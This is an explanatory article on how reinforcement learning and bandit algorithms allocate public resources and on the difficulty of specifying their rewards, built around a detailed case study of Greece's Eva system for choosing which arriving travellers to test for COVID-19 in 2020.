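# What deployed reinforcement learning systems allocating public resources reveal about reward specification

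## What does it mean for an algorithm to allocate public resources by maximising a reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its later decisions to maximise the total. In a video game, the reward might be the score. Since about 2019, a few governments, charities and research groups have used such programs to allocate scarce public resources, including laboratory tests for travellers at a border, health workers' phone calls to new mothers, and cash grants for people looking for work. Before any of these programs could learn, someone had to do reward specification, which means deciding what the reward would measure, over what period, for whom and under which constraints.

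Choosing the reward is hard because the outcomes an agency wants, such as healthy mothers or people in steady work, tend to appear late or cost a lot to measure. Designers therefore reward something they can measure instead, called a proxy. A proxy observed early and used in place of a later outcome is a surrogate outcome. For example, having a job after six weeks might stand in for having one after a year. The program receives data only on the proxy, so it cannot learn to correct for any difference between the proxy and the outcome the agency wants.

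### How a bandit learns

Most of the programs that allocate public resources in this way are bandits, which are among the simplest learning algorithms of this type. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which the algorithm has K options, called arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward. The rewards from each arm vary randomly around a fixed average, which the algorithm doesn't know at the start.

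A clinic might have a short appointment reminder and a long one. The short reminder brings in 30% of patients and the long one 20%, but the clinic doesn't know this. If it sends everyone the long reminder from the start, it will never learn that the short one works better. If it always alternates between them, it will keep sending long reminders well after its records show that they work less well. Choosing an option in order to learn about it is called exploration, and choosing the one that currently looks best is called exploitation. Every bandit algorithm divides its choices between the two in some way.

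The usual yardstick is regret, the reward lost by not having picked the best arm every time:

R(T) = μ\*·T − Σ μ(aₜ)

Here μ\* is the average reward of the best arm, and μ(aₜ) is the average reward of the arm picked in round t. Over 1,000 patients, the clinic could expect 300 attendances if it sent only short reminders and 250 if it alternated, so alternating has a regret of 50 attendances.

Algorithms differ in how fast their regret grows. One crude method tries every arm a set number of times and then commits to the one that did best. Slivkins proves that its regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T to the power ⅔. A method that checks the results as it goes, and drops an arm once the evidence against it is strong enough, reduces this to about the square root of T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds are 10,000 and 1,000. Thompson sampling, also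 widely used, picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. Its choices start close to even and shift towards the better arm as results come in.

Slivkins notes that bandit algorithms were originally meant for designing medical trials that yield useful data while harming patients as little as possible. The same problem arises in public services, because each time the algorithm explores, someone may get a less useful option.

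Regret also takes the reward as given. An algorithm has zero regret if it collects as much reward as possible, even when the reward is a bad proxy.

### Contexts, restless people and later consequences

A contextual bandit uses features of the person or case to choose an arm. It searches for the best policy, meaning a rule that maps features to arms, because an arm that suits one kind of person may be useless for another. In *An adaptive targeted field experiment*, Caria, Gordon and colleagues (2024) used such an algorithm to assign help to jobseekers in Jordan. It worked with sixteen groups defined by nationality, sex, education and employment history, according to *Job Search Assistance for Syrian Refugees in Jordan*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes. The choice of features determines which differences between people the algorithm can respond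 to.

In the bandits described so far, an arm stays the same while nobody picks it. A restless bandit instead treats each person as an arm that can change state whether or not anyone helps, and only a fixed number of people can get help in each period. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a restless bandit that an Indian charity used to decide which mothers would get a call from a health worker. In any given week, each mother is either listening to the charity's recorded health messages or not, and four probabilities describe how she moves between those two states with and without a call.

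Working out the best possible plan for thousands of such people is computationally hopeless in general, so planners score each person with the Whittle index, which the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. Imagine a bonus λ, paid in units of reward, for leaving a person alone this week. The index is the smallest bonus that makes leaving her alone exactly as good as calling her:

W(s) = inf { λ : Q_λ(s, no call) = Q_λ(s, call) }

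Q_λ is the total future reward expected from taking an action in state s when the bonus is on offer. If only a large bonus would justify skipping someone, a call to her is worth a lot. Each week, the people with the highest scores get the calls.

The index ranks people by the gain from acting, which is easy to confuse with need or with the chance of success. Suppose neither Asha nor Meena listened last week. Asha has a 60% chance of listening next week with a call and a 50% chance without one. For Meena, the figures are 30% and 5%. If the two are otherwise alike, Meena gets the call because it raises her chance of listening by 25 percentage points and Asha's by only 10, even though Asha is more likely to listen with or without a call.

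Full reinforcement learning covers any problem in which today's decision changes tomorrow's situation. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this criterion to distinguish it from a contextual bandit, in which the action affects only the immediate reward. The standard model for full reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the action also affects the next state. A restless bandit is in effect many small Markov decision processes sharing one budget. When a process has no natural end, designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the program maximises the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. The effective horizon is then 1/(1 − γ) periods. With weekly decisions, that is about ten weeks when γ is 0.9 and nearly two years when γ is 0.99.

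*Beyond Ads* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference between a bandit problem and full reinforcement learning with a city that maintains bridges, pipes and buildings. In the bandit version, the city sends inspectors to whatever most needs repair now, while in the full reinforcement learning version it looks for a maintenance schedule that keeps future costs down, since repairing a bridge this year changes its state next year. By choosing a framework, the designer decides whether later consequences count, which is part of specifying the reward. In practice, designers often describe a contextual bandit as reinforcement learning.

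### Writing the objective

Nearly all of these problems fit one template. Choose the policy that maximises

E [ Σₜ Σᵢ rᵢ,ₜ ], summed over periods t = 1 … T and over people i in P,

subject to Σᵢ cᵢ·aᵢ,ₜ ≤ B in every period.

The reward from person i in period t is rᵢ,ₜ, and aᵢ,ₜ equals 1 if that person gets the resource and 0 if not. Providing the resource to person i costs cᵢ, and B is the budget. E is the expected value, used because outcomes depend partly on chance. The algorithm finds the policy. People have to supply the measure r, the period T (or the discount factor), the population P whose outcomes count, and the constraints, which may include more than the budget.

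The people who specify a reward also decide, often without meaning to, what to leave out. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) points out that costs outside the reward go uncounted. For example, if a news recommender is rewarded for clicks, editors respond by writing clickbait, and the reward doesn't account for that change. The paper also shows that the meaning of an objective depends on the period it covers. "Minimise travel time" requires different behaviour from a self-driving car whose task is to stay in its lane than from one that must cross a whole city. The paper proposes keeping a Reward Report, a regularly updated document that records what a system optimises, whom it affects and how both change over time.

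For an objective with all its parts on show, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, are a good source. They imagined a programme of free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, and tested it in simulation only. The value of a single case is

r = (a + c₁·y) × (1 + c₂·f)

where a is 1 if the client gets a ride, y is 1 if the client turns up in court, and f is 1 if the client often comes into contact with the police. That last term is there because a missed date can lead to an arrest warrant, and a warrant is more dangerous to somebody the police stop often. Put c₁ at 2 and c₂ at 1, for illustration. A client with frequent police contact who gets a ride and appears is then worth 6, and any other client with the same result is worth 3. A ride still earns something when the client fails to appear, because the imagined policymaker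 regards the help as good in itself.

Average spending per client must also stay under a cap, and the objective subtracts a penalty for each group in proportion to the gap between average spending on that group and average spending on everybody. The penalty is included because rides cost more over longer distances, so a program that buys the most court appearances per dollar will favour people who live near the courthouse. Court records can help to estimate who will appear, but they cannot determine c₁, c₂ or the size of the penalty, which express what somebody values.

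A second aim can enter an objective as a weighted term or as a limit. Henderson and colleagues write out both forms for tax audits, where the agency wants revenue and also an accurate estimate of how much tax goes unpaid. In the weighted form the algorithm minimises regret plus α times the error in the estimate, so enough extra revenue can pay for a worse estimate. In the limit form it maximises revenue among plans whose estimates stay within a stated error, and no sum of money buys a breach. (A limit implies a price too, though nobody has to say it aloud.)

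Officials may resist putting a monetary value on a public benefit. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* describes how Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues designed Eva, the system that chose which travellers Greece would test for COVID-19 in 2020. When the team planned the laboratory network, policymakers were "reluctant or unable" to weigh infections caught against money spent on transport. The team therefore varied the weights, showed policymakers the resulting plans and how many infections each would catch, and let them choose.

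### A hundred calls

An invented example shows how the choice of measure can change who should get help. A health service can make 100 calls to women in two groups, each with more than 100 members. A call raises the chance that a woman listens to the service's health messages by 10 percentage points in group A and by 5 in group B. Because women in group B have fewer other sources of advice, each one who listens gains three times as much health benefit as a listener in group A.

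Calling only group A gains the service 10 listeners and calling only group B gains it 5, so an algorithm rewarded for the number of listeners will call group A. If one group A listener's health gain counts as one unit, calling group A produces 10 units of health and calling group B produces 15. Group B should therefore get the calls if the goal is health, and a service that maximises listening gives up a third of the health it could have produced. Splitting the calls evenly gives 7.5 listeners and 12.5 units of health, which maximises neither. Because every call within a group is worth the same, maximising either measure sends all the calls to one group unless somebody adds a constraint.

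More data on listening makes the allocation worse. At first the algorithm's estimates are rough, and it sends some calls to group B to explore. As the estimates improve, they favour group A more clearly, and the calls to group B almost stop. The data never include the threefold difference in health because nobody measures health.

A rough study would be enough for the service to choose the reward, though, if it could show whether a listener in group B gains more than twice as much as a listener in group A, because the answer changes at that point.

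The period over which the reward is counted can cause the same reversal, even if every listener gains equally. Suppose calls add 10 listeners in group A for one week and 5 in group B for three weeks. Counting listeners over one week favours group A by 10 to 5, but counting weeks listened over three weeks favours group B by 15 to 10.

### Why public agencies are not advertisers

Much of the modern use of bandit algorithms developed on the web, where the reward is close to what the operator wants. In Slivkins's standard example, a site chooses which of several ads to show a visitor, and the advertiser pays a fixed amount if the visitor clicks. The reward arrives almost immediately and is the revenue the site wants.

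Henderson and colleagues use the term "advertisement fallacy" for applying advertising methods in government without adapting them. They say that both researchers and agencies that buy off-the-shelf algorithms do this. Their paper surveys possible uses, mostly in American federal agencies, and reports no trial of its own, so its argument depends on the cases it describes.

Several of those cases concern what the reward should include. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, may want both to find the worst polluters and to estimate how common violations are across all the facilities it regulates. An algorithm that inspects only the most likely offenders helps find polluters but gives the agency a badly skewed sample for the estimate. Some agencies can't drop the estimate because the law requires it.

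The feedback an algorithm learns from can also be late or inconsistent. Brazil's federal anti-corruption agency audits local governments, and an audit can take years, so the agency must choose a whole year's batch before it learns how the last one turned out. Delays probably vary with the size of the government, so the results available at any moment are not a representative sample of the audits under way. In restaurant inspections, two health inspectors can give the same restaurant drastically different scores, and an algorithm rewarded for recorded violations may send inspectors wherever inspectors are strictest.

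Conditions also change while an algorithm is in use, and agencies often have little data for adapting to them. A new variant of a virus can make last month's test results misleading, and an amended food safety law can change the fields on the form. An agency sees results only where it looks, so early mistakes can reinforce themselves. Henderson and colleagues cite work on predictive policing in which an algorithm could keep selecting the same neighbourhoods even when the underlying crime rates were random.

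American administrative law forbids "arbitrary and capricious" decisions, a constraint that advertisers seldom face. On one reading, this rules out decisions based on accidental correlations, even those that predict well. The paper's example is a hospital model that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals treated asthmatic patients quickly and thoroughly. Using the model to allocate care would have taken that treatment away from patients who depended on it to survive.

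The contrast between public and private systems is a little overstated. Private systems also have feedback loops and bad proxies, and Henderson and colleagues themselves cite research in which a recommender could learn to change its users' preferences to reach its goals. The difference in duties seems hardest to dismiss. A shop can decide that some customers aren't worth the price of an ad, but an agency may owe the people it passes over a service, an explanation or at least inclusion in the statistics.

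Even so, Henderson and colleagues do not reject the methods. They argue that agencies already trade exploration against exploitation through an unwritten mix of random checks and inspectors' intuition. A written objective gives outsiders something specific to examine and correct, and the random part of a learning algorithm produces evidence about whether the system works. Both benefits depend on the agency publishing the objective and keeping the randomness.

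### Systems in use and systems on paper

A system is deployed when it makes decisions about real people or cases, in routine service or in a field trial. As in Gazi and colleagues' usage, "deployed" describes the algorithm rather than the service around it, which can run without it. The Indian charity, for example, sent recorded messages to mothers whether or not an algorithm was scheduling the calls.

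Tests on past data and simulations are weaker evidence. People in old records can't react to the new policy, and the records include outcomes only for the cases that somebody selected at the time. A simulation has to fill these gaps with assumptions. In one calculation, for example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assume that every client who gets a ride will appear in court.

Deployment in government is recent. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, a study of audit selection at the US Internal Revenue Service, wrote that the public sector had not yet widely adopted such methods. Bastani and colleagues believed that Eva was the first bandit to run at national scale in a high-stakes public service. By June 2026 *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) listed public policy and public health among the fields in which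 bandits are increasingly common. Three deployed systems and two that remained on paper have detailed published accounts:

| Place | Dates | Resource | Reward | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 40 ports of entry (Bastani and colleagues) | 6 August to 30 October 2020 | COVID-19 tests for arriving travellers | Infected travellers without symptoms found; reliable estimates of infection rates were a second aim | Deployed in national service |
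| India (Verma and colleagues) | Project from spring 2020 to summer 2025; in service from April 2022 | Weekly calls from health workers | 1 for each woman who listens to a recorded message for more than 30 seconds that week, otherwise 0 | Deployed in field trials and routine service |
| Jordan, three cities (Caria and colleagues; J-PAL) | Enrolment from February to November 2019 | Cash, information or planning support for jobseekers | Participants in formal jobs; learning which help works was a second aim | Deployed in a field trial |
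| United States (Henderson and colleagues, 2022) | Audit data from 2006 to 2014 | Tax audits | Change in tax owed after the audit | Tested on past data |
| Santa Clara County, California (Chohlas-Wood and colleagues) | Court cases from 2017 to 2019 | Rides to court | Weighted value of rides and court appearances, less a penalty for unequal spending between groups | Simulation of a hypothetical programme |

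## How did Greece decide which travellers to test for COVID-19?

Greece reopened to tourists on 1 July 2020 because it "couldn't take the economic hit anymore", Hamsa Bastani, one of the designers of its testing system, said in WBUR's *How Greece used AI to reopen its borders and curb COVID* (2022). It could not test everyone who came, because staff and laboratories could manage only about 5,400 tests a day, and some 42,000 households a day filed arrival forms in August and September.

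Other European governments handled the same shortage by sorting countries into four colour-coded lists, according to *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues. People from white-listed countries could enter freely, those from grey-listed countries had to show a negative test taken before travel, those from red-listed countries had to quarantine, and those from black-listed countries could not make non-essential trips. Governments assigned the colours from published national figures on cases, deaths and the share of tests that came back positive. Greece first planned to test arrivals at random, which requires no data.

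Kimon Drakopoulos, a Greek operations researcher at the University of Southern California, had meanwhile emailed the prime minister and the head of the national COVID-19 task force to offer help. The prime minister replied within hours, according to *Greece used AI to curb COVID* (2021), an editorial in Nature. Drakopoulos, Bastani and their colleagues then built a system called Eva, which ran from August to October and selected about 17% of arriving households in the peak months. Its selections determined who was swabbed at the border, but its designers calculated afterwards how it compared with other ways of testing.

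### The objective

Eva was to maximise the expected number of infected travellers without symptoms that it found:

E [ Σₜ Σₓ Σₑ Tₓₑ(t) · Rₓ(t) ]

subject to Σₓ Tₓₑ(t) ≤ Bₑ(t) and Tₓₑ(t) ≤ Aₓₑ(t).

Here Tₓₑ(t) is the number of tests given on day t to travellers with features x at entry point e, and Rₓ(t) is the unknown share of travellers with those features who are infected. The first constraint keeps each entry point within its budget of tests, Bₑ(t), which the General Secretariat of Public Health set. The second limits the tests assigned to each group to the number of its members arriving, Aₓₑ(t). Every infection counts equally, regardless of who carries it or where that person is going.

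The designers' second aim was to estimate reliably how common infection was among travellers from each country, but the formula contains no term for this. To some extent it didn't need one, because good estimates help to find infections later. If the system had tested only the groups with the highest estimated risk, within days it would have had no recent results for the groups at medium risk, and it would have missed a sudden rise in infections among them.

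But ministries also wanted the estimates for other purposes, such as deciding where to send mobile testing units. To serve this second aim, the team adjusted the algorithm so that every group with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests in 14 days. Bastani and colleagues describe this as roughly enough to tell a group with 0.5% infected from one with 0.1%. The expected difference is small, since 500 tests would find an average of 2.5 infections in the first group and 0.5 in the second. In the terms that Henderson and colleagues use for tax audits, the second aim was a limit rather than a weighted term.

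### From a form to a list of people to test

One member of each household had to complete a Passenger Locator Form at least 24 hours before arrival, with details including country and region of origin, age group and gender. In a typical fortnight, the forms covered about 170 countries and 17,000 regions. With ten age groups and three gender options, that makes more than 500,000 kinds of traveller, far too many to estimate an infection rate for each from a few thousand tests a day.

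Eva therefore began with one type per country. Each week it looked for features that predicted positive tests better than the country alone, using LASSO regression, a statistical method that sets the weight of most candidate features to zero. If Madrid appeared riskier than the rest of Spain, for example, Eva replaced the type "Spain" with "Madrid" and "Spain outside Madrid". Over the season it added only a handful of regional types and none based on age or gender.

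The team then estimated how common infection was in each type of traveller. Only about 2 tests in 1,000 came back positive, and the team used only the last 14 days of results because infection rates changed quickly. With so little data, dividing positives by tests gives a very unreliable estimate. Bastani and colleagues checked this method on the data available on 1 September and found that it did worse than guessing zero for every country. Its typical error was at least 1.8 percentage points, nine times the usual infection rate.

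Eva used an empirical Bayes estimate instead, which pulls each type's figure towards the average:

r̂ = (S₀·r₀ + x) / (S₀ + n)

In this formula, x is the number of positives among n tests, r₀ is the average rate across comparable types, and S₀ sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward that average. The effect is the same as adding S₀ imaginary tests to each type's results, with a share r₀ of them positive. If r₀ is 0.2% and S₀ is 200, the imaginary tests contain 0.4 positives. A country with one positive in 50 real tests then gets an estimate of 1.4/250, or 0.56%, whereas simple division would give 2%. If all 50 tests had been negative, the estimate would be 0.16% rather than zero. With 100 positives in 5,000 tests, it would be 1.93%, because the real tests far outnumber the imaginary ones.

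In ordinary Bayesian statistics an expert might choose r₀ and S₀ from prior knowledge. "Empirical" means that the system calculated both from recent test results, separately for countries on the white, grey and black lists. The average r₀ is the mean of x/n over the types. For the strength, let M₂ be the mean of x(x − 1)/(n(n − 1)), which estimates the average squared infection rate. Then

S₀ = (r₀ − M₂) / (M₂ − r₀²).

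The denominator measures how much the true rates differ between types. If the rates hardly differ, S₀ is large and every estimate stays near the average. An S₀ of 200 with an average of 0.2% means that the true rates have a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points.

The team also tried a more powerful prediction method, a gradient boosted machine, which combines many small decision trees. They added one invented positive case from one country and retrained the model. The resulting changes in other countries' estimates ranged from an 81% fall to a 504% rise. The estimate that fell by 81% had started above 3%, high enough for officials to discuss travel restrictions, and epidemiologists watching the daily figures could not have explained the change.

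### Scoring the types

Eva then gave each type a score called an optimistic Gittins index, after John Gittins, whose work on bandits the Whittle index later extended. Imagine that Greece could trade a test on this type for a guaranteed rate of finds, λ. The index is the λ at which the two options are equally good:

λ = (1 − γ)·E[R] + γ·E[max(R, λ)]

R is the type's uncertain infection rate, and γ is the weight on the future. The score is "optimistic" because it is calculated as if one more round of testing would reveal R exactly and Greece could then keep whichever option was better.

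The index favours types whose rates are uncertain. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a type's rate is either 0.1%, with probability three-quarters, or 0.9%, with probability one-quarter. Its average rate is 0.3%, but its index is 0.42%, so it would get a test ahead of a type known to have a rate of 0.4%. The team looked only one day ahead when valuing information, because results went out of date so fast. In doing so, it also chose the period over which the reward counts.

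The estimates could understate uncertainty, for instance when infections in a country had just begun to rise. The team therefore reduced the evidence behind each type, real and imaginary, to between a tenth and a half of the original amount before scoring. This leaves the estimate unchanged but widens the uncertainty around it, which raises the index. The team tuned the size of the reduction to enforce the floor of 500 tests.

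Eva also had to choose a whole day's tests at the start of the day, and laboratories took up to two days to return results. A standard index algorithm tests the traveller type with the highest score, then uses the result to recalculate the scores before choosing again. Without new results, it would pick the same type for thousands of tests.

Eva handled this by counting each assigned test as if it had already returned its expected result. For the country at 0.56%, each pending test adds 0.0056 of a positive and 0.9944 of a negative. After 100 of them the totals are 1.96 positives in 350 tests, which is still 0.56%, but the standard deviation of the estimate has dropped from 0.47 to 0.40 percentage points. This lowers the country's index, and other types move ahead. Bastani and colleagues recalculated the plan for 1 September with and without this step. Without it, the algorithm would have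 tested more than half the travellers from a country with 0.54 infections per 1,000 and only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. When the step was included, the algorithm chose nearly all the travellers from the second country and very few from the first.

When a type reached the top of the ranking, Eva assigned the test to the entry point with the most tests left, to save tests at small ports for rare types that arrived nowhere else. This shortcut could produce odd results. On one day, the type with the lowest risk received many tests because its members had landed where capacity was plentiful. Within each type and port, Eva picked travellers at random. Those selected gave a sample on arrival and isolated for 24 to 48 hours. Anyone who tested positive then went into quarantine, and contact tracing began. Eva used all the results to update its estimates.

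After a spike in mid-August, about 40% of tests went to travellers whom a purely exploiting algorithm would not have chosen. Most of these travellers were at moderate risk, so exploration lowered the average estimated infection rate among everyone tested by only about 20%. By the system's own estimates, Greece therefore caught about a fifth fewer infections on a given day than it could have.

### How many more infections Eva found

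Bastani and colleagues compared Eva with other policies using inverse propensity weighting, which reweights Eva's results by how likely each policy was to test each type of traveller. They published only ratios and kept the number of infections confidential. Each percentage in the table is the number of infections another policy would have found, as a share of the number Eva found, and the figure after ± is one standard deviation.

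| Rule for choosing travellers | August and September | Eva's advantage | October | Eva's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.1% ± 8.7 | 1.85 times | 73.4% ± 11.0 | 1.36 times |
| Cases per head in country of origin | 69.0% ± 9.4 | 1.45 times | 91.5% ± 11.7 | 1.09 times |
| Deaths per head | 72.7% ± 10.6 | 1.37 times | 88.8% ± 10.5 | 1.13 times |
| Share of tests positive | 79.7% ± 9.3 | 1.25 times | 87.1% ± 10.4 | 1.14 times |

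The comparison with random testing in peak season is convincing, though the advantage ranges from 1.6 to 2.2 within one standard deviation. In October, Eva's lead over the rules based on national statistics was small enough to be due to chance. The designers attribute the drop to tests being less scarce. Greece tested 18% of arrivals in peak season and 31% in October, and the more people an agency can test, the less it matters how it chooses them.

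Only the comparison with rules based on national statistics isolates the value of learning. Those rules need the same forms and nearly the same infrastructure as Eva, and differ mainly in ignoring earlier border test results. The national statistics had obvious faults. In the months before Eva started, 51% of the daily figures for tests performed were missing, and Spain once reported a large negative number of deaths to correct its earlier totals. Published case numbers also lagged behind infections among travellers, most often by nine days. German visitors to Greece were younger than Germans in general, so national averages described a different population.

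Bastani and colleagues also tested whether a more sophisticated use of the same statistics would have worked better. They trained models to identify countries whose travellers had an infection rate above 0.5%, as measured by Eva. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-risk example above a randomly chosen low-risk one, so guessing scores 0.5. Four models that used cases, deaths, tests and the share of tests that were positive scored between 0.504 and 0.523. A fifth that could also learn a separate adjustment for each country scored 0.622.

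Near-chance prediction is hard to reconcile with the table, where rules based on the same statistics find clearly more infections than random testing. One likely reason is that the models were scored on every country, large or small, while a testing rule gains most from the few countries that send many visitors. The models were also scored against Eva's own estimates, and errors in those estimates would pull any model's score towards 0.5. So the statistics predicted risk poorly, but probably not as poorly as the AUROC scores alone suggest.

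### Trade-offs that officials would not put into numbers

Greece also used Eva's estimates to decide which countries to grey-list. Here the algorithm only made recommendations, and the COVID-19 task force and the prime minister's office decided. They grey-listed ten countries, from Bulgaria and Romania in late July to Poland in early October.

Requiring a test before departure kept out some infected people but also deterred healthy ones, since tests were expensive and hard to get that summer. Bastani and colleagues estimate that a week after a grey-listing, arrivals from the country were 39% lower than they would have been and the infection rate among those who still came was 44% lower. In theory, someone could have calculated the infection rate at which grey-listing became worthwhile. But the designers found it hard to get such preferences from decision-makers, who "preferred to retain some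 flexibility" to consider other factors.

A fixed cut-off would have made explicit how many visitors Greece was willing to give up to keep out one infected traveller. Suppose the two averages apply to 10,000 travellers with an infection rate of 0.5%, the level at which the task force usually began to discuss grey-listing. Before the measure, 50 of them are infected. Afterwards, 6,100 come and 17 are infected, so Greece gives up 3,900 visitors to keep out 33 infected ones, or about 120 for each. At an infection rate of 0.25%, it gives up about 240 for each. Leaving the decision to officials let them weigh other matters, but it also meant that nobody outside could see what trade-off they had accepted or whether it was the same for every country.

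Eva's designers estimate that its early warnings kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7% (± 1.2) of the number it caught in peak season. They assume that without Eva the government would have grey-listed the same countries nine days later.

Officials were reluctant to decide how much transport cost an extra infection caught would justify, but this did little harm in planning the laboratory network. The objective was the expected number of infections caught, minus β for each route between a port and a laboratory and γ for each port that had to stock two kinds of swab. As the team varied these weights, the plans ranged from 31 routes to 43, but the extra routes raised the expected number of infections caught only slightly. Limiting each port to one kind of swab did not reduce that number. Almost any reasonable weights would have led to a similar network, so officials could choose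 a plan by judgment. Grey-listing was harder, because each country added to the list reduced the number of visitors.

Some of the team's collaborators at first objected to exploration because they thought it wasteful to test travellers from countries with moderate estimates. The team persuaded them with a chart of each traveller type's estimate and its margin of uncertainty, which later became a regular part of officials' dashboards. A country with a moderate estimate and a wide margin might be among the riskiest. The designers also preferred the Gittins index to Thompson sampling partly because its choices were easier to explain. The index gives each type one fixed score that an official can look up, whereas Thompson sampling depends on random draws.

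### What a count of infections leaves out

Greece wanted to receive tourists without setting off outbreaks. The number of infections detected at the border is a proxy for that goal, but it treats all infections as equally harmful. Suppose one traveller has a 0.3% chance of being infected and will spend a week alone in a cottage, where an infected person would infect 0.5 others on average. Another has a 0.2% chance and is coming to work in a hotel, where an infected person would infect three. Leaving uncertainty aside, Eva would test the first traveller before the second, although testing the second prevents four times as many further infections. The form asked for travellers' destinations within Greece, and the Ministry of Civil Protection combined these with Eva's estimates to send mobile testing teams to areas at risk, but the destinations were not used in the reward.

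Researchers proposed objectives closer to the intended outcome. Slides hosted by SLMath, a mathematics institute in California, give the example of minimising the share of people infected at some future date. Keeping hospital admissions under a threshold is one of many alternatives they mention. Malenica, Coyle and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sequential Surveillance with Network and Temporal Dependence*, name two ways testing helps control an epidemic: it finds people who would infect others, and it tracks the outbreak so that later measures can be better targeted. Eva's formula rewards only the first of these. Chevalier, Sy and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal use of COVID-19 Ag-RDT screening at border crossings*, modelled border screening as a way to prevent community transmission.

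Any of these would have required a model of how the virus spread, and scientists still disagreed about whether people caught it from surfaces and how long they stayed contagious. A test result arrived in two days and didn't require such a model. This was a good reason to use the proxy in the summer of 2020, but a weaker reason to keep it once better evidence existed.

The reward also did not count the burden on the people tested. At 2 positives per 1,000 tests, about 499 of every 500 people who isolated while they waited for results were not infected. USC Marshall's *A Data-Driven Reopening*, an announcement from Drakopoulos's business school, played this down, saying that those tested were usually on their way within 24 hours "without wasting valuable vacation time". Because Eva used every test in the budget, its reward affected only who bore the burden, while the officials who set the budget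 determined the total.

Kasy and Teytelboym (2020), in *Adaptive targeted infectious disease testing*, put both kinds of harm into the objective. In their approach a test is worthwhile because it can change a decision. Let p be the chance that someone is infected, C_R the cost of releasing an infected person, C_Q the cost of quarantining a healthy one, and c the cost of a test. Ignoring what a result teaches about other people, and treating the test as perfect, it pays to test when

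c < p·C_R and c < (1 − p)·C_Q.

Suppose the authority assigns a loss of 1 to each test, 500 to releasing an infected traveller and 20 to quarantining an uninfected one. It should then test everyone whose chance of infection is between 0.2% and 95%, release those below that range and quarantine those above it without a test. It would therefore test travellers of intermediate risk, which seems to be the opposite of Eva's policy of testing the riskiest first.

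At the Greek border the two would have mostly agreed. No group of travellers was anywhere near 95% likely to be infected, so anyone left untested would have been let in, and the value of a test rose with p just as it did for Eva. The two would differ if the harm from a false release varied between travellers, as with the cottage and the hotel, or if some groups were so likely to be infected that the authority would learn little from testing them.

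### Limits on the data

Before designing the algorithm, the team met lawyers, epidemiologists and officials to decide what questions the form could include. European data protection law requires an authority to collect no more data than a task needs, a principle called data minimisation. The team asked for origin, age and gender, which research at the time suggested were predictive. They left out occupation because they considered it invasive, though it might have helped. The form contained no questions about health, according to AlgorithmWatch's *ADM Systems in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, and the government promised to keep travellers' data for 23 days. The team never had access to personal records. Their code ran on the government's servers and used data with the names removed.

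These limits constrained Eva as much as the supply of tests did, although the formula doesn't include them. The government insisted on one form per household, so the form gave the age and gender only of the person who filled it in. Bastani and colleagues think this is probably why neither feature ever predicted a result. Eva therefore gave travellers from the same place the same chance of selection at a given port, whether they were students or retirees. It could have chosen the same types without collecting anyone's age or gender.

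Privacy criticism of Greece's pandemic response mostly concerned measures other than traveller testing. *The COVID-19 Pandemic as a Stress Test on the Right to Protection*, an article in the European law journal eucrim, argues that the country went beyond what was necessary and proportionate, but its three cases are text-message permits to leave home, the tracking of patients, and the data protection authority's guidelines. The European Parliament's science and technology unit, STOA (2020), even called machine learning "essential" for making effective use of passenger forms.

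### Objections from outside

Scientific reviewers were divided. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies machine learning in medicine, wrote in a commentary published beside the designers' paper in Nature that Eva "markedly increased the efficiency of testing". He treats its results as a warning about the blunt rules used elsewhere. Low (2021) reposted the commentary on a blog, with a summary line that gives Eva's advantage over random testing as two to four times in peak season. The average for the whole season was 1.85 times. Nature's editorial was more guarded about the next such system and urged scientists to help lay the "legal, ethical and logistical groundwork". In April 2021, the Data Science Lab at the University of Piraeus had published a review of an earlier version of the paper, arguing that "deficiencies and biases" in its methods left the claims for Eva's accuracy unjustified.

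Two days after Greece went back into lockdown on 7 November 2020, a Greek association of computing professionals sent the ministries an open letter, Ένωση Πληροφορικών Ελλάδας's *SARS-CoV-2* (2020). The association asked where anyone could read a full description of the algorithm, who had reviewed it, and on what data the government had tested it before use. Drakopoulos replied the next day that the team had volunteered, without a tender or a fee, and was still writing its papers because the system had been running until the week before.

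Ένωση Πληροφορικών Ελλάδας was not satisfied and objected in a second letter that the government had started using a research model at the border before outsiders could assess how well it was likely to work. The designers later released their code and a long technical account, which addresses the complaint about secrecy but not the one about timing. In their defence, waiting for peer review would have meant testing travellers at random all summer, and later evidence suggests that Greece would then have caught about half as many infected travellers in the peak months.

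The association also wanted Eva's error rates, including how many infected travellers it had passed as safe. Drakopoulos replied that the question was not well posed, because the answer depends on how many people arrive and how many tests there are. That is true, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. In peak season, testing 18% of arrivals at random would have caught about 18% of the infected ones. Eva caught 1.85 times as many, or about 34%, so roughly two in three infected travellers entered Greece undetected. The same calculation gives about 42% caught in October, when there were fewer visitors and a larger share of them were tested.

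## Did rewarding listening improve the health of mothers in India?

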